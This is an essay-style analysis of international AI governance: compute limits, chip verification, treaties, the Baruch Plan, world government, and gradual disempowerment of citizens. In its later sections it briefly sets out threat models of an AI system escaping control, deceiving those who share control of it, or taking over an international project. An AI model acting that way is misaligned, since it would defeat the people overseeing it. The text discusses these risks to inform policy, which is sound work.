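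Vaynman and Volpe want the leading states and companies to do something similar with AI by forming a “cartel” that sets common standards for military systems. Members might digitally watermark military AI, run it on special chips or isolated networks, and make its reasoning easier for people to follow. They would audit one another. Outsiders would have to accept the standards to buy military AI or receive security guarantees, much as countries must accept safeguards to buy civilian nuclear technology from members of the Nuclear Suppliers Group.

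Companies might join an AI agreement for commercial reasons. American chemical firms took part in the Chemical Weapons Convention partly because exclusion from regulated markets could have cost them $600 million a year. Governments are also major buyers of AI and can refuse to buy from companies that ignore the rules.

The cartel's members would give up some military secrecy, but outsiders would bear a greater burden because they would have to follow rules written by others. The cartel's main weakness is that a watermark identifies only systems whose owners want them identified. Vaynman and Volpe hope that early standards would make later cheating harder, as Iran's treaty commitments made its nuclear work harder to hide. Even if every member complied, the cartel would do little to reduce the danger of losing control of AI, because a labelled military system could be just as hard to control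 as an unlabelled one.

### Limits on computing power

The dead zone is a stronger objection to rules about how countries use AI than to limits on the computing power they use to train it, because inspectors can count a data centre's chips without knowing what the data centre is for.

Large training runs are also hard to hide. Nvidia's H100, an older chip, performs roughly 4 × 10^14 useful calculations a second during training. A run of 10^26 calculations over 100 days would need about 29,000 H100s and, with cooling, around 40 megawatts of power, as much as 30,000 American homes use. A government could much more easily conceal a run one-hundredth the size, which would need only about 290 chips and could fit in an ordinary office building.

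| What inspectors want to know | How they could check | What the host gives up |
|---|---|---|
| Where the large data centres are | Satellite images of buildings, power lines and cooling equipment | Almost nothing, since rivals already look |
| How much power a site uses | Electricity records or meters | A rough measure of its AI capacity |
| How many chips a country has | Chipmakers' sales records and counts on site | Access to its data centres |
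| Whether its chips are training a forbidden model | Secure records from a sample of chips | Some technical secrets, unless encryption protects them |
| Whether its researchers have better algorithms | Interviews, informants and access to code | Commercial and military secrets |
| Whether anyone is doing small training runs | Searches of ordinary offices and computers | Much of its people's privacy, for patchy results |

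Yonadav Shavit's 2023 paper *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* proposes a way to do the fourth check. AI chips would occasionally save a snapshot of the model they were working on. The owner would keep records of its training runs, and inspectors would test whether the snapshots matched the records. Inspectors wouldn't have to examine every chip. If a government had diverted 1% of its declared chips to a secret project, a random sample of 300 would have a 95% chance of including at least one diverted chip.

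Sampling can't find chips that a government never declared, so inspectors would also have to track chips from the factory. Vaynman and Volpe doubt that AI has a bottleneck where governments could control it, and point out that DeepSeek built competitive models despite American restrictions on chip sales to China. DeepSeek's success shows that a country can work around a rival's embargo, but it is weaker evidence that a country could hide thousands of chips from inspectors it had agreed to admit, especially while so few companies make the most advanced chips. It also shows that developers can do more with fewer chips, which is a problem for any limit on computing power.

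### A moratorium, a convention or a joint project

Some people want to halt progress towards superintelligence entirely. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI, 2026) believes that anyone who builds superhuman AI with present methods will most likely cause a catastrophe. Its governance team has drafted a treaty, which *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2026) describes in detail. Under the treaty, people could keep using today's safe AI applications, but countries would limit the size of training runs, track AI chips, and ban research that could lead to superintelligence or make the treaty harder to verify.

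The research ban would restrict countries' freedom more than the limits on chips would. A government would have to stop its own scientists working on certain ideas and show its rivals that it had. Scientists have accepted limits on nuclear weapons research, but AI research needs no uranium, and a useful discovery may look like ordinary mathematics. Scher and colleagues believe the treaty would be technically sufficient if countries adopted it today, but they concede that new methods could make it less effective and that governments don't yet have the political will to adopt it.

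A more flexible agreement would allow AGI once enough people judged it safe. *AI National Security Scenarios*, by Cass-Beggs and da Mota, reports on a 2025 workshop in Ottawa for about 30 officials, researchers and people from industry. One resulting recommendation is that nobody should develop AGI or superintelligence until a legitimate and qualified process finds the global risk tolerable. Scientists would help decide which systems needed approval, and citizens would have a say in how much risk to accept. If the United States and China refused to cooperate, other countries could prepare an agreement for them to join later. This could allow benefits that a permanent ban would rule out, but each government would have to accept that an international process could refuse it permission.

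In *Idea*, a forum post on “the intelligence explosion convention”, MacAskill (2026) suggests postponing most of the negotiation. Countries would agree now on a clear, verifiable sign that an intelligence explosion was beginning. When that sign appeared, they would call a global convention and spend about a month drafting treaties on subjects such as AI safety, resources in space, the protection of democracy and the rights of digital beings. Countries could send delegates if they verifiably paused their most advanced AI work for that time and didn't steal anyone's models. The United States would probably still make the main decisions, as it did when it largely wrote the United Nations Charter.

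The convention is easy to agree to because no government yet has to give up anything specific. Nobody knows for certain who will be ahead when the time comes, so each government has some reason to want fair rules. But the leading state would learn it was ahead before it had to keep its promise, and might deny that the agreed sign had appeared. A month is also very little time to settle questions that governments have argued about for decades. The plan would work better if governments drafted most of the treaties beforehand and used the month to sign them.

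Countries could share advanced AI most fully through a joint project to build AGI. MacAskill, whose series on international AGI projects was published by Forethought in January 2026, thinks a coalition of democracies would be safer than any single builder. Partners could watch one another from inside the project, which might reveal more than occasional inspections. Each would give up the right to build a rival system. They would also have to decide who could use the finished AI and who could order it to stop.

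A coalition of democracies would exclude China, so it could turn a race between two countries into one between two blocs. Karl Mueller suggests that such a coalition might still reassure Beijing if America's allies seemed likely to restrain Washington. China's leaders would have less reason to feel reassured if the United States controlled the computers and could expel its partners. Including China would address the rivalry more directly, but each country would then worry that the other's engineers might copy the shared model for use at home.

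### Cheating, leaks and hidden weapons

Leopold Aschenbrenner considers a safety treaty “fanciful” once superintelligence is close. He thinks a country could break out of it too easily, and that governments that took the dangers seriously would also see how much they could gain by cheating. Hunter Ash, quoted in the LessWrong post, adds that a country that has lost the race to AGI can't retaliate by starting to build its own. Two answers to this are the threat of sabotage and early detection, which lets a country resume its own project before the cheater finishes.

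Imperfect inspection can protect an agreement even when the countries would otherwise be in a prisoner's dilemma. In the game with a 10% risk of disaster, a country that cheats expects a payoff of 7 if it succeeds, but only 2.5 if inspectors detect the cheating early enough for its rival to catch up. Cheating is therefore worse than restraint if the chance of being caught in time is above 44%.

Late detection is much less useful. If a secret project's head start would still let it win more than 78% of the time after being discovered, a state benefits from cheating even if inspectors are certain to find the project. Vaynman and Volpe similarly think their cartel could survive only if secret advantages were brief and limited. Whether secret advantages in AI would be brief and limited depends on how fast it improves. Annual inspections might be enough if a breakthrough took five years to exploit,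 but they would be useless in an intelligence explosion that took three months.

Inspectors can also accuse a country that has done nothing wrong. If there were a 5% chance each year of a false alarm ending the treaty, the treaty would have a 40% chance of collapsing within ten years. Countries could reduce this danger by requiring a second inspection before anyone resumed racing, but the delay would also give a country that really was cheating more time.

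Better algorithms would weaken a limit on computing power even if everyone obeyed it. If the number of calculations needed for the same result fell by two-thirds each year, a training run of 10^24 calculations would match today's run of 10^26 in a little over four years. The limit would have to keep falling, and inspectors would have to check smaller and smaller groups of chips, eventually including those at universities and ordinary businesses. If restrictions on research slowed the improvement to 30% a year, the same change would take almost 18 years. This is the best argument for the research ban in MIRI's treaty, even though the ban would restrict scientific freedom. Without a ban, a limit on computing power might still give safety researchers a few more years.

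Hidden military use is less of a problem for a limit on all large training runs, since the limit would apply whatever the model was for. But armies could still secretly use existing models. For example, a company could legally train a model to manage deliveries, and an army could adapt it to plan attacks. Counting chips would not reveal this. An agreement could tolerate some hidden military use if it aimed only to prevent superintelligence, but not if it aimed to stop an arms race.

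The rewards for keeping an agreement matter as well as the penalties for breaking it. Mueller thinks rewards work best when they continue over time and depend on good behaviour. A joint project could give its members new medicines or computing power every year instead of promising them a share of AGI at the end. A member that cheated would then lose something immediately, and members wouldn't have to wait years to find out whether their partners were honest.

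The gain from cheating depends partly on whether AGI could defeat nuclear deterrence. If Fearon is right that it couldn't, winning the race is worth less than many people fear. In the game with a 10% risk, cutting the winner's prize from 10 to 7 lowers the expected value of racing alone from 7 to 4.3. Joint restraint would still be worth 5, so it would be stable if each government trusted the other to keep to it.

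## Would controlling AI require a world government?

A sovereign state can leave any treaty it signs, so an agreement to limit AI lasts only as long as its most powerful members want it to. Some people conclude that enforcing the limits would require a world government. Scientists and philosophers said much the same about the atomic bomb in 1945. The war they expected without a world government did not happen, even though no such government was formed.

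### “One world or none”

The slogan “One World or None” appeared in the full title of The Nation's *Atom Bomb* (1945), published twelve days after the destruction of Hiroshima.

Albert Einstein argued in *Control of Atomic Bomb*, which newspapers printed in October 1945, that the bomb had only made an old problem more urgent. He thought that wars were inevitable as long as powerful nations were sovereign, and that an atomic war might kill two-thirds of humanity. He wanted the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union to found a world government and commit to it the secret of the bomb and all their military strength. He proposed that Moscow write the first draft of the constitution, to calm Soviet suspicions. He rejected a gradual approach because he thought small steps would frighten America's rivals as long as it kept the bomb secret.

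The world government Einstein proposed could intervene in any country where a minority oppressed a majority, and he gave Spain and Argentina as examples. He admitted that a minority ruled the Soviet Union too, but didn't think this threatened world peace. His proposal itself therefore exempted a founding member from a rule meant for every other country.

Einstein (1947), in *Atomic War or Peace*, described a world government in more detail. Countries would keep only local police and pool the rest of their forces in mixed units, so that soldiers didn't serve only in their home regions. The government would deal with security and preferably nothing else. No member could secede, and he accepted that this might lead to civil war. If the Soviet Union refused to join, the others should start without it and let it join later. He thought world government was certain to come, and that the open question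 was how much people would suffer first. If it came through another war, it would rest on the victor's army.

In *The Bomb and Civilization*, the philosopher Bertrand Russell (1945) wanted an international authority to control all uranium and have the sole right to make atomic bombs, but he called the idea Utopian because neither the United States nor the Soviet Union would agree to it. He thought the United States could use its temporary lead in atomic weapons to force all other countries to disarm, but doubted that it would. Failing that, he hoped the next world war would leave one power strong enough to keep the peace.

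Russell soon came to favour threats. *Bertrand Russell and Preventive War* (Perkins, 1994) shows that from 1945 to 1947 Russell publicly supported threatening the Soviet Union with war unless it accepted international control, and expected it to give way. By May 1948 he was writing privately that he didn't think the Russians would yield without a war. Perkins considers the difference morally important because only in the later position was Russell recommending something he expected to end in war, but Soviet leaders would have faced the same ultimatum either way. The Soviet atomic test in 1949 ended any hope of a quick victory.

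The most precise forecast is in *The Future of Mankind*, an essay in Russell's 1950 collection *Unpopular Essays*. He predicted that before the end of the century, “unless something quite unforeseeable occurs”, humanity would die out, return to barbarism after a catastrophic loss of population, or unite under one government with a monopoly of all the major weapons. By 1950 Russell had been arguing for more than thirty years, since long before the atomic bomb, that only an authority with exclusive control of the major weapons could secure a lasting peace.

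*Einstein's Postwar Campaign to Save the World from Nuclear Destruction*, published in Teaching Social Studies, describes how the Federation of American Scientists took the argument to the public in an inexpensive paperback, *One World or None*. The contributors, who included Compton and Bohr, covered more than the title suggests. Louis Ridenour's chapter was called "There is no defence" and Einstein's "The way out", but Leo Szilard asked whether inspections could avert an arms race, and Irving Langmuir examined the alternatives to an arms race.

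### The Baruch Plan

For a few months in 1946 the American government officially supported part of this programme. A board of consultants that included the physicist Robert Oppenheimer set out the plan in *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 1946), usually known as the Acheson–Lilienthal report. The report started from a declaration by the United States, Britain and Canada that atomic weapons were destructive beyond anything known before, that no adequate defence against them existed, and that no nation could keep a monopoly on them. The officials who forwarded the report thought an agency with only police powers offered little hope, because only a promise would restrain the national programmes it watched.

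The board therefore wanted an international agency to do the dangerous work itself. *The Race to Nonproliferation* (Summerscales, 2026) lists the powers of this Atomic Development Authority. It would own and control all uranium and thorium mining, oversee research and production, inspect for secret weapons programmes, and license peaceful uses. It also had to stay at the forefront of nuclear science, because an agency that only enforced rules might not recognize a new threat. Under such a monopoly, a country that opened its own uranium mine would break the rules whatever it planned to do with the ore. Everything that wasn't dangerous would stay under national or private control. The plan would have created a world monopoly over one industry, which is far less than a world government.

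America would have given up its advantage in stages. The officials estimated that the first disclosures might shorten a well-equipped country's five-year bomb programme by up to a year. America would eventually have had to stop making bombs, but the report left the date to a later political decision.

The American delegate, Bernard Baruch, presented a revised plan to the United Nations on 14 June 1946. He opened by telling the delegates that they had come to choose “between the quick and the dead” (Williams 2005). Baruch had added sanctions against violators and a rule that no great power could veto them. The United States would start destroying its own bombs only after the plan was in force. The Soviet reply, the Gromyko Plan, put disarmament first and international control afterwards.

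Each government was asking the other to take the risk first. Baruch's plan would have required the Soviet Union to admit foreign inspectors while America was still armed. Gromyko's would have required America to give up its arsenal before anyone could check whether Soviet scientists had stopped working on a bomb. Those scientists were still working on one, with help from spies at Los Alamos.

Zaidi and Dafoe (2021), in *International Control of Powerful Technology*, argue that several causes would each have been enough to make the plan fail. The United States and the Soviet Union had very different expectations and conflicting interests around the world, and mistrust had been growing since early 1945. By the middle of 1946, the American administration had lost any hope it once had for the plan. Oppenheimer later described it as “a negotiating position, not a basis for agreement”. Einstein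 blamed both governments. The United States had refused to promise not to use the bomb first, while Soviet leaders rejected any supranational authority on principle, because they feared that their social system, and with it their power, wouldn't survive under it.

Zaidi and Dafoe also draw a more hopeful lesson from the episode, which is that proposals that would normally look naive can become official policy and even win over hard-headed realists. They think a spectacularly disruptive technology and a sense of crisis in world affairs make this more likely, as quoted in BlueDot Impact's *Historical case studies of technology governance and international agreements*. But they warn that such support can be cynical or short-lived. They also say that this is a single case, and that historians know much less about the Soviet side.

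### Was the choice a false one?

The UN commission stopped work in 1949, and the United Nations formally dissolved it in 1952. The nuclear powers went on to build well over 50,000 weapons and relied on fear of retaliation to prevent their use. The International Atomic Energy Agency, founded in 1957, never owned any mines. By then geologists had found that uranium was far more common than people had thought in 1946, so owning every mine was no longer practical.

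The record of arms control counts against Einstein's warning that small steps would help to bring on war. Governments banned most nuclear tests in 1963, agreed to limit the spread of nuclear weapons in 1968, and capped some missiles and missile defences in 1972. Satellites and seismic sensors let the superpowers check on each other without the inspectors that Moscow had refused to admit. Signore Galilei's *The failed plan to centralize the world's nukes* (2026), a blog post about what the plan implies for AI, suggests that partial, targeted enforcement may be far more feasible than a single powerful monopoly. *Cold War to Code War*, by the campaign group ControlAI, which wants limits on AI, blames the plan's failure on states' reluctance to give up sovereignty, and calls the sacrifice that arms control requires “largely symbolic”. This understates what Baruch asked of the Soviet Union, which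 would have lost its veto and much of its secrecy.

Russell's forecast can be tested because he gave a date. Suppose he was 95% confident that one of his three outcomes would arrive within 50 years. That is about 6% a year, which would have given the world only a 1% chance of reaching 2026 without any of them. He was almost certainly too confident. But if the risk of nuclear war had been 1% a year, the chance of avoiding one from 1950 to 2026 would have been about 47%. Survival until now is therefore weak evidence against a 1% annual risk, which would make a nuclear war in the next 80 years slightly more likely than not.

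Some escapes from nuclear war did depend on luck. In September 1983, a Soviet satellite system reported that five American missiles were on their way. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, guessed correctly that it was a false alarm, but another officer might have reported an attack. Matthew Rendall, a scholar of international relations, argued in 2007 that nuclear deterrence may make war between great powers rarer while leaving later generations exposed to a much worse one. If he is right, people living now benefit from deterrence while their descendants bear most of the risk.

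Russell and Einstein were wrong to think that sovereign states couldn't survive the bomb for long, but nobody has shown that they can survive it indefinitely. The failure of the Baruch Plan shows that governments may reject a world authority even if the world badly needs one. Anyone who believes that AI requires such an authority has to explain why governments would accept it this time.

### The vulnerable world

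Nick Bostrom has argued that technology could require strong global authority. In a 2006 essay, he wrote that life on Earth will probably end up under a singleton, his term for a single highest authority. He pointed to the long growth of political units from bands to chiefdoms, city-states and nations, and to technologies such as surveillance that could help one authority keep control. A singleton could be a government, but also a superintelligent machine or a moral code that everyone enforced. It could stop arms races and other destructive competition, but a bad singleton would be bad for all of civilization.

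Nick Bostrom's 2019 paper *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most balls so far have been beneficial or mixed. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it. Bostrom hypothesizes that continued technological progress will eventually produce one, and that it will very probably devastate civilization unless people leave the "semi-anarchic default condition". In this condition, states can't reliably prevent individuals from doing terrible things, no authority can reliably make states cooperate, and people's motives vary so much that someone will always be willing to cause mass destruction.

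He distinguishes several kinds of vulnerability. A technology might let small groups cause mass destruction, as would happen if anyone could make a nuclear bomb in a kitchen. It might give an advantage to whichever great power strikes first. It might give millions of people a reason to do slightly harmful things that together cause a catastrophe. Or it might carry a danger that nobody notices until it is too late. AI could produce any of these, through home-made pathogens, a disarming first strike, careless competition between developers, or a system that escapes control.

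Different dangers would require different kinds of authority. One that could stop a great-power war might be unable to stop a lone terrorist, which would take extremely effective policing. Suppose AI made it possible for a million people to release a deadly pathogen, and each had a one-in-a-million chance of trying in any year. The chance that at least one would try is about 63% a year. Police who stopped 99% of attempts would reduce the risk of a successful attack to 1% a year, which still adds up to 39% over 50 years. If a tenth of these people lived in a country that refused to police them, the risk of an attack from that country alone would be more than 9% a year.

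This is the strongest reason to think that some dangers call for worldwide enforcement. It also explains why the idea frightens people, since enforcement that effective might require watching everyone all the time. Bostrom imagines a wearable device that sends encrypted video to monitoring stations, and he acknowledges the danger of despotism. The argument depends on there being a black ball for which nobody finds a defence. Faster vaccines or better air filters, for example, could reduce the risk from pathogens without any new political authority.

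### Is a world state coming anyway?

The political scientist Alexander Wendt argued in 2003 that a world state is inevitable, probably within one or two centuries. He defined a world state as a worldwide monopoly on the legitimate use of organized violence. Countries could keep their own governments, cultures and even armies, but they could no longer decide for themselves to use force.

Wendt argues that two things drive the world toward a single state. As weapons become more destructive, disorder does more harm. People and nations also want others to recognize them as equals with rights, and they resist those who refuse. Wendt thinks any order that denies someone this recognition is unstable, and that this instability moves the world through five stages.

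It starts with a system of states that don't recognize one another's right to exist and may conquer whomever they can. Constant danger leads them to form a society of states, which accept one another's sovereignty but still fight limited wars. As those wars become too destructive, a world society develops in which members expect to settle disputes peacefully, though it can't protect them from a state that breaks the rules. They then adopt collective security, agreeing to defend any member under attack. But each can still withdraw when helping is inconvenient, so small countries can't rely on this protection until a world state makes it binding.

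Vaughn Shannon replied in 2005 that this leaves too little room for human choice, since leaders might decide to stop at collective security or go backwards. Wendt answered that people can choose freely at each step while the system as a whole still tends in one direction, much as individual molecules move unpredictably while a gas fills its container. This reply keeps the theory consistent but makes it hard to test. The members of the European Union have come close to collective security among themselves, while Russia's 2022 invasion of Ukraine looks like a return to conquest. Wendt could treat the invasion as a temporary setback, because his theory allows a century or more for its prediction to come true.

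Wendt also thinks a world empire wouldn't last, because its subjects would keep fighting for recognition. Past empires had to rely on soldiers and officials who might sympathize with rebels. AI could remove much of this dependence by watching the population and operating the weapons. An unjust order might then last even if everyone under it wanted it to end. Even if Wendt is right, AI could arrive long before his world state forms, and that state may come too late to control it.

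### A government nobody could leave

Immanuel Kant, who wanted peace among republics, feared in 1795 that a single world monarchy would become a "soulless despotism" and then collapse into anarchy, but a despotism with advanced AI might never collapse.

The economist Bryan Caplan argued in 2008 that world government would remove one of the main checks on totalitarian rule. People living under a dictatorship can compare their lives with those of foreigners, and some can escape. Rulers who fall behind their rivals also have a reason to reform. Under a world government there would be no foreigners to copy, flee to or ask for help. There might also be no outside enemy able to defeat it in the way the Allies defeated Nazi Germany.

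A small chance of tyranny is much more serious if tyranny can't end. Suppose a democratic government has a 0.2% chance each year of becoming a tyranny. If tyrannies last 50 years on average, people will live under one about 9% of the time in the long run. If tyranny is permanent, the chance of living under it is 18% after a century and 63% after 500 years, and keeps rising. Anyone designing a world authority would therefore have to think about how to remove it as well as how to choose it.

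In 1945, Einstein said that he feared the tyranny of a world government, but added, “I fear still more the coming of another war.” Russell accepted that a world government might well begin as a tyranny. *Russell's view of life without world government* quotes his argument from *Unpopular Essays* that societies have almost always established government first and made it compatible with personal liberty later. This is true of many countries, but their people often won liberty through rebellion, emigration or foreign support, which a world government with superintelligent surveillance might be able to block.

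### Mutual restraint without a ruler

The political theorist Daniel Deudney thinks there is a better option than either anarchy or world government. In *Bounding Power* (2007), he argues that people need protection both from violence between groups with no common authority and from a ruler nobody can restrain. His alternative, which he calls "negarchy", guards against both dangers by having members restrain one another, with none of them in charge.

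Deudney's main example is the American union between the adoption of its constitution and the Civil War. The states gave up the right to make war on one another or run their own foreign policies, but they kept their militias. The federal government had several branches that could block one another, and only a small standing army. Deudney thinks the need for such restraints grows as people become able to do more harm at a greater distance. Separate states may be safe enough when armies take months to arrive, but not when missiles take half an hour. He would apply the same principle to nuclear weapons through arms control that leaves states with fewer weapons and makes the remaining ones slower and harder to use.

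The American union also shows how such an arrangement can break down. Its members disagreed over slavery, some seceded, and more than 600,000 people died in the war that followed. This happened even though the states had more in common than the United States and China do, including a language and a recent revolution.

Deudney and Devanshu Singh applied this tradition to AI in a 2024 article, *Bounding Superpowers*. Its subtitle presents the control of superintelligence as a matter of public safety and republican constitutionalism. Rendall and colleagues cite it among works on whether whoever reaches superintelligence first could take over the world. A constitutional approach would try to ensure that nobody could use a superintelligence alone. For example, several governments might have to approve each large training run, while one country housed the computers and another held the keys needed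 to operate them.

The voting rules would matter a great deal. Suppose five governments share control of an AI system, and each has an independent 20% chance of wanting to misuse it. If all five must agree before anyone can use it, the chance of misuse is 0.03%. But if each is 90% likely to approve a legitimate use, all five will approve it just 59% of the time. If three votes are enough, legitimate uses pass 99% of the time, but the chance of misuse rises to almost 6%. The chance of misuse could be higher than these figures, because the governments might share an interest in dominating everyone outside the group.

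This approach also assumes that the parties can restrain one another. James Madison, who helped design the American constitution, expected ambitious officials to resist other ambitious officials of roughly equal ability. A superintelligence might deceive all of them or offer each one a private bargain. Dividing control among people makes it harder for a human dictator to seize the system, but it doesn't ensure that the system obeys them.

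### How far AI resembles the bomb

Zaidi and Dafoe chose to study the early nuclear years because influential people in a country with a monopoly on the bomb seriously considered giving that monopoly up. Like AI, the bomb depended on complex, fast-moving science, and governments were uncertain about its effects. But Zaidi and Dafoe also list many differences between the two, several of which are in the table.

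| | Atomic weapons in the late 1940s | Advanced AI |
|---|---|---|
| Who builds it | Governments | Mostly private companies |
| Civilian value | Unclear | Already large in many industries |
| How it spreads | Each bomb needs scarce material from large plants | A copied model can run on any suitable computers |
| Proof of danger | Two destroyed cities | Disputed and partly theoretical |
| Accidents | A device that makes no choices | A complex system that may act in ways nobody intended |
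| Value of more | Levels off once a state can retaliate | No obvious limit |

Private ownership might make AI easier to control, because governments can license and inspect companies under existing laws without creating a world authority. But they can't easily make other governments do the same, and companies may move their work to wherever the rules are loosest.

A plan like the one of 1946 would be much more disruptive for AI because of AI's civilian value. The Atomic Development Authority could have owned every uranium mine without taking over the rest of the economy. The board titled one chapter "The Problem Has Definable Boundaries", and AI's boundaries are much less clear. The closest equivalent to uranium is the advanced chip, but chips also run hospitals, banks and telephone networks. An authority that owned them all would control far more of daily life than its planners intended.

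Secrecy is less useful for AI than it was for atomic weapons in 1946, because AI models can be copied. A thief with enough computers could run thousands of copies of a finished model, whereas stealing an atomic bomb would yield only one bomb. Zaidi and Dafoe wrote in 2021 that AI research was more public and international than nuclear work had been. Leading companies have since become more secretive about their best models, which makes AI more like the nuclear case and makes it harder for governments to know what their rivals have.

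The nuclear balance became more stable partly because a country that could survive an attack and still destroy its enemy's cities gained little from doubling its arsenal. If additional AI capability keeps bringing additional power, rivals will have no similar point at which to stop. Sovereign states may still survive, as they did after 1945, if nuclear weapons continue to deter invasion whatever happens in AI. But the threat of retaliation deters only attacks, so it wouldn't prevent a government or company from accidentally building a system it can't control.

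The risk that someone loses control of a superintelligence grows with the number of developers. If five independent projects each have a 5% chance of losing control, the chance that at least one does is about 23%. A single international project with the same 5% risk would be much safer, and without competitors it could also take more time. But it would be the kind of authority that the Acheson–Lilienthal report proposed, one that works at the frontier so that it can recognize threats. An Atomic Development Authority might have had its uranium stolen, but an international AI project could be taken over by its own system. If that happened, no rival project would have a system powerful enough to stop it.

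## Could states lose power to companies or to AI systems?

Plans to control AI through treaties or a world government depend on governments being in charge at home. Advanced AI could weaken a government until companies or AI systems made the important decisions, or give it so much power that it no longer needed its citizens.

Governments have often served their people because they needed them as workers, taxpayers and soldiers, which gave ordinary people bargaining power. The sociologist Charles Tilly argued in 1990 that this dependence pushed states to become more responsive. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) applies his idea to AI. It cites South Korea and Taiwan, where autocratic governments had to invest in schooling and the rule of law, which helped turn both countries into democracies within about two generations. Even dictators depend on police officers,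 who may refuse orders to shoot.

AI could remove a government's financial reason to educate its citizens. Suppose, for illustration, that a government spends $100 on schooling that raises a person's lifetime earnings by $400, and it taxes earnings at 30%. It gets $120 back, so the schooling pays for itself. If AI halves the extra earnings, the government gets back only $60. It would then lose money on the schooling, though it might still fund it because voters demand it or its leaders care about children.

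### Gradual disempowerment

People influence institutions deliberately when they vote, strike or boycott a company. They also have influence because every economy, culture and state has needed people to function. Kulveit and colleagues think this second kind of influence may matter more, and that it is easy to overlook because nobody has seen a society without it. In their account, people could lose it without any AI system plotting against them, by handing over one task after another because AI does it better or more cheaply, while those who refuse lose out to competitors.

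In the United States, about 60% of national income pays for labour, and consumers account for about 70% of spending. If AI took over people's work, they would have less to spend, and companies would have less reason to make what they wanted. This change could reinforce itself, because students who expect AI to take over a profession won't train for it, and employers will then need AI even more.

In the milder version of this future, people grow richer but control a shrinking part of the economy. In the harsher one, AI-run businesses outbid people for land and energy, and basic goods become unaffordable even though society is very wealthy. In a simplified model that Kulveit and colleagues adapt from work by the economists Korinek and Suh, wages rise at first and then collapse before AI can do every job. A few years of rising wages would therefore be a poor guide to the long-term trend.

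Culture depends on people too. Ideas that ruined the communities holding them have usually died out with those communities, which limited the harm they could do. AI systems could keep such ideas going without human believers. One small example is "Sydney", the moody and sometimes hostile character that Microsoft's Bing chatbot took on in early 2023. Users posted their conversations with it, newspapers wrote about it, and both ended up in the training data of later models. A few lines of prompting can now bring out similar behaviour in models from other companies.

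Kulveit and colleagues compare the possible result to the position of Indigenous peoples in North America, who can make and share their art more widely than before but have little power over the states around them. Carvalho (2025), an Oxford academic, sees the damage that colonialism did to Indigenous cultures as the closest precedent for an AGI that concentrated the world economy and broke democratic institutions. He presents this as an unlikely extreme and thinks a future of abundance and unprecedented freedom is also possible.

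The state could lose its dependence on people in several ways at once. AI companies could provide its tax revenue, and automated surveillance and weapons could replace human police and soldiers in a national government just as they could in a world empire. Laws drafted by AI systems might become too complicated for anyone to follow without AI, so elected politicians would have to rely on AI to interpret them. Rivalry between countries would speed up these changes, because a government that insisted on human soldiers and officials might fall behind its rivals.

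Taxing the AI companies to pay everyone an income would keep people fed but leave them dependent on a government that no longer needed them. Kulveit and colleagues admit that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping the process. They suggest ways to detect it, such as measuring AI's share of the economy separately from labour's and capital's, or counting how many major business decisions AI systems make. Labour's share of American income has stayed near 60% for over a century, so a long and steep fall would be strong evidence for the first part of their argument.

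In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026), a philosopher at the Czech Academy of Sciences, objects that people in this story hardly fight back. He points out that all its feedback loops make the problem worse. In real societies, people argue about new technologies and organize when they feel threatened. They may do so even before the technology arrives. The expectation of advanced AI could be enough to cause a social upheaval, which Jedlička calls a “social singularity”, just as depositors who believe that a bank will fail can ruin it by withdrawing their money.

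Kulveit and colleagues anticipate part of this objection. They think companies would use their growing wealth to influence politics and public opinion, so resistance would become harder the longer people waited. A general strike is a serious threat only while the economy needs workers. Jedlička is probably right that a slow, quiet decline is unlikely, but the alternative he describes could include violent conflict inside the countries that lead in AI.

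### Is AI like oil?

*The Intelligence Curse* (Drago and Laine, 2025) compares a country that lives off AI to one that lives off oil. Economists call the oil-dependent country a rentier state because most of its income comes from a resource instead of from taxes on its people's work. Its rulers have little financial reason to build schools or fair courts, and many such countries are poorer and less free than would be expected from their resources. Drago and Laine expect AI to have a stronger effect because oil runs out and needs people to pump it and guard the wells, whereas AI would keep improving and could run and guard its own facilities.

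They also suggest that if rich countries came to rely on taxing AI companies as heavily as Norway and Saudi Arabia rely on oil, it would be a sign that the curse was taking hold. Oil provides about 30% of government revenue in Norway and 75% in Saudi Arabia. In 2022, taxes on all companies provided 11.5% in the average country in the OECD, a group of mostly rich democracies.

But oil states turn out very differently. *The Intelligence Curse* cites Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog's comparison of Oman and Equatorial Guinea. Both countries had autocratic rulers who came to power in the 1970s, and both had resource income of slightly more than $8,000 per person from 1995 to 2014. In Oman, deaths of young children fell from 159 per 1,000 births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea, they fell from 263 to 109. Eibl and Hertog think the countries differ because rulers who face a credible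 threat of revolt spend money on welfare to stay in power. *The Intelligence Curse* argues that a ruler with AI surveillance and armed drones would have much less to fear from a revolt.

The statistical evidence is also mixed. In 2001, the political scientist Michael Ross compared 113 countries and found that those that relied more on oil exports tended to be less democratic. Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo objected in 2011 that countries such as Saudi Arabia and Denmark differ in many ways besides oil. They instead followed individual countries over time, some from as early as 1800, and found no general tendency for resource wealth to make a country more authoritarian. Jørgen Andersen and Ross replied in 2014 that oil began to harm democracy only in the 1970s, when many governments took control of their oil from foreign companies and started collecting most of the profits. If they are right,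 a government that owned its AI companies or taxed them very heavily would be more tempted to rule undemocratically than one that left the profits in private hands.

Democracy seems to offer some protection if it is established before the wealth arrives. Masi and Ricciuti found in 2019 that most countries became less democratic after discovering oil, but that those that were already quite democratic did not. Norway was a stable democracy with honest officials before it found oil, and its oil fund now holds more than $300,000 for each citizen. This is encouraging because the countries likely to develop AGI first, apart from China, are democracies. But Norway still needs its people, who do nearly all the country's work, pay most of its taxes and serve in its army. Even this best case is therefore weak evidence about what would happen in a state that didn't need its people.

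Drago and Laine's example of the Democratic Republic of Congo fits their argument less well. The country has minerals worth an estimated $24 trillion, yet almost three-quarters of its people lived on less than $2.15 a day in 2024. In the passage they quote, the World Bank blames this poverty on a long history of war, upheaval and authoritarian rule. The Congolese state has never been strong enough to do without its people, and it has barely governed much of the country.

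### Too strong or too weak

The economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson describe freedom as a "narrow corridor" between these two dangers. They call a state that overpowers society a despotic Leviathan, after Thomas Hobbes's name for the sovereign. A state too weak to protect people or enforce laws is an absent Leviathan. They argue that people stay free only where state and society grow strong together.

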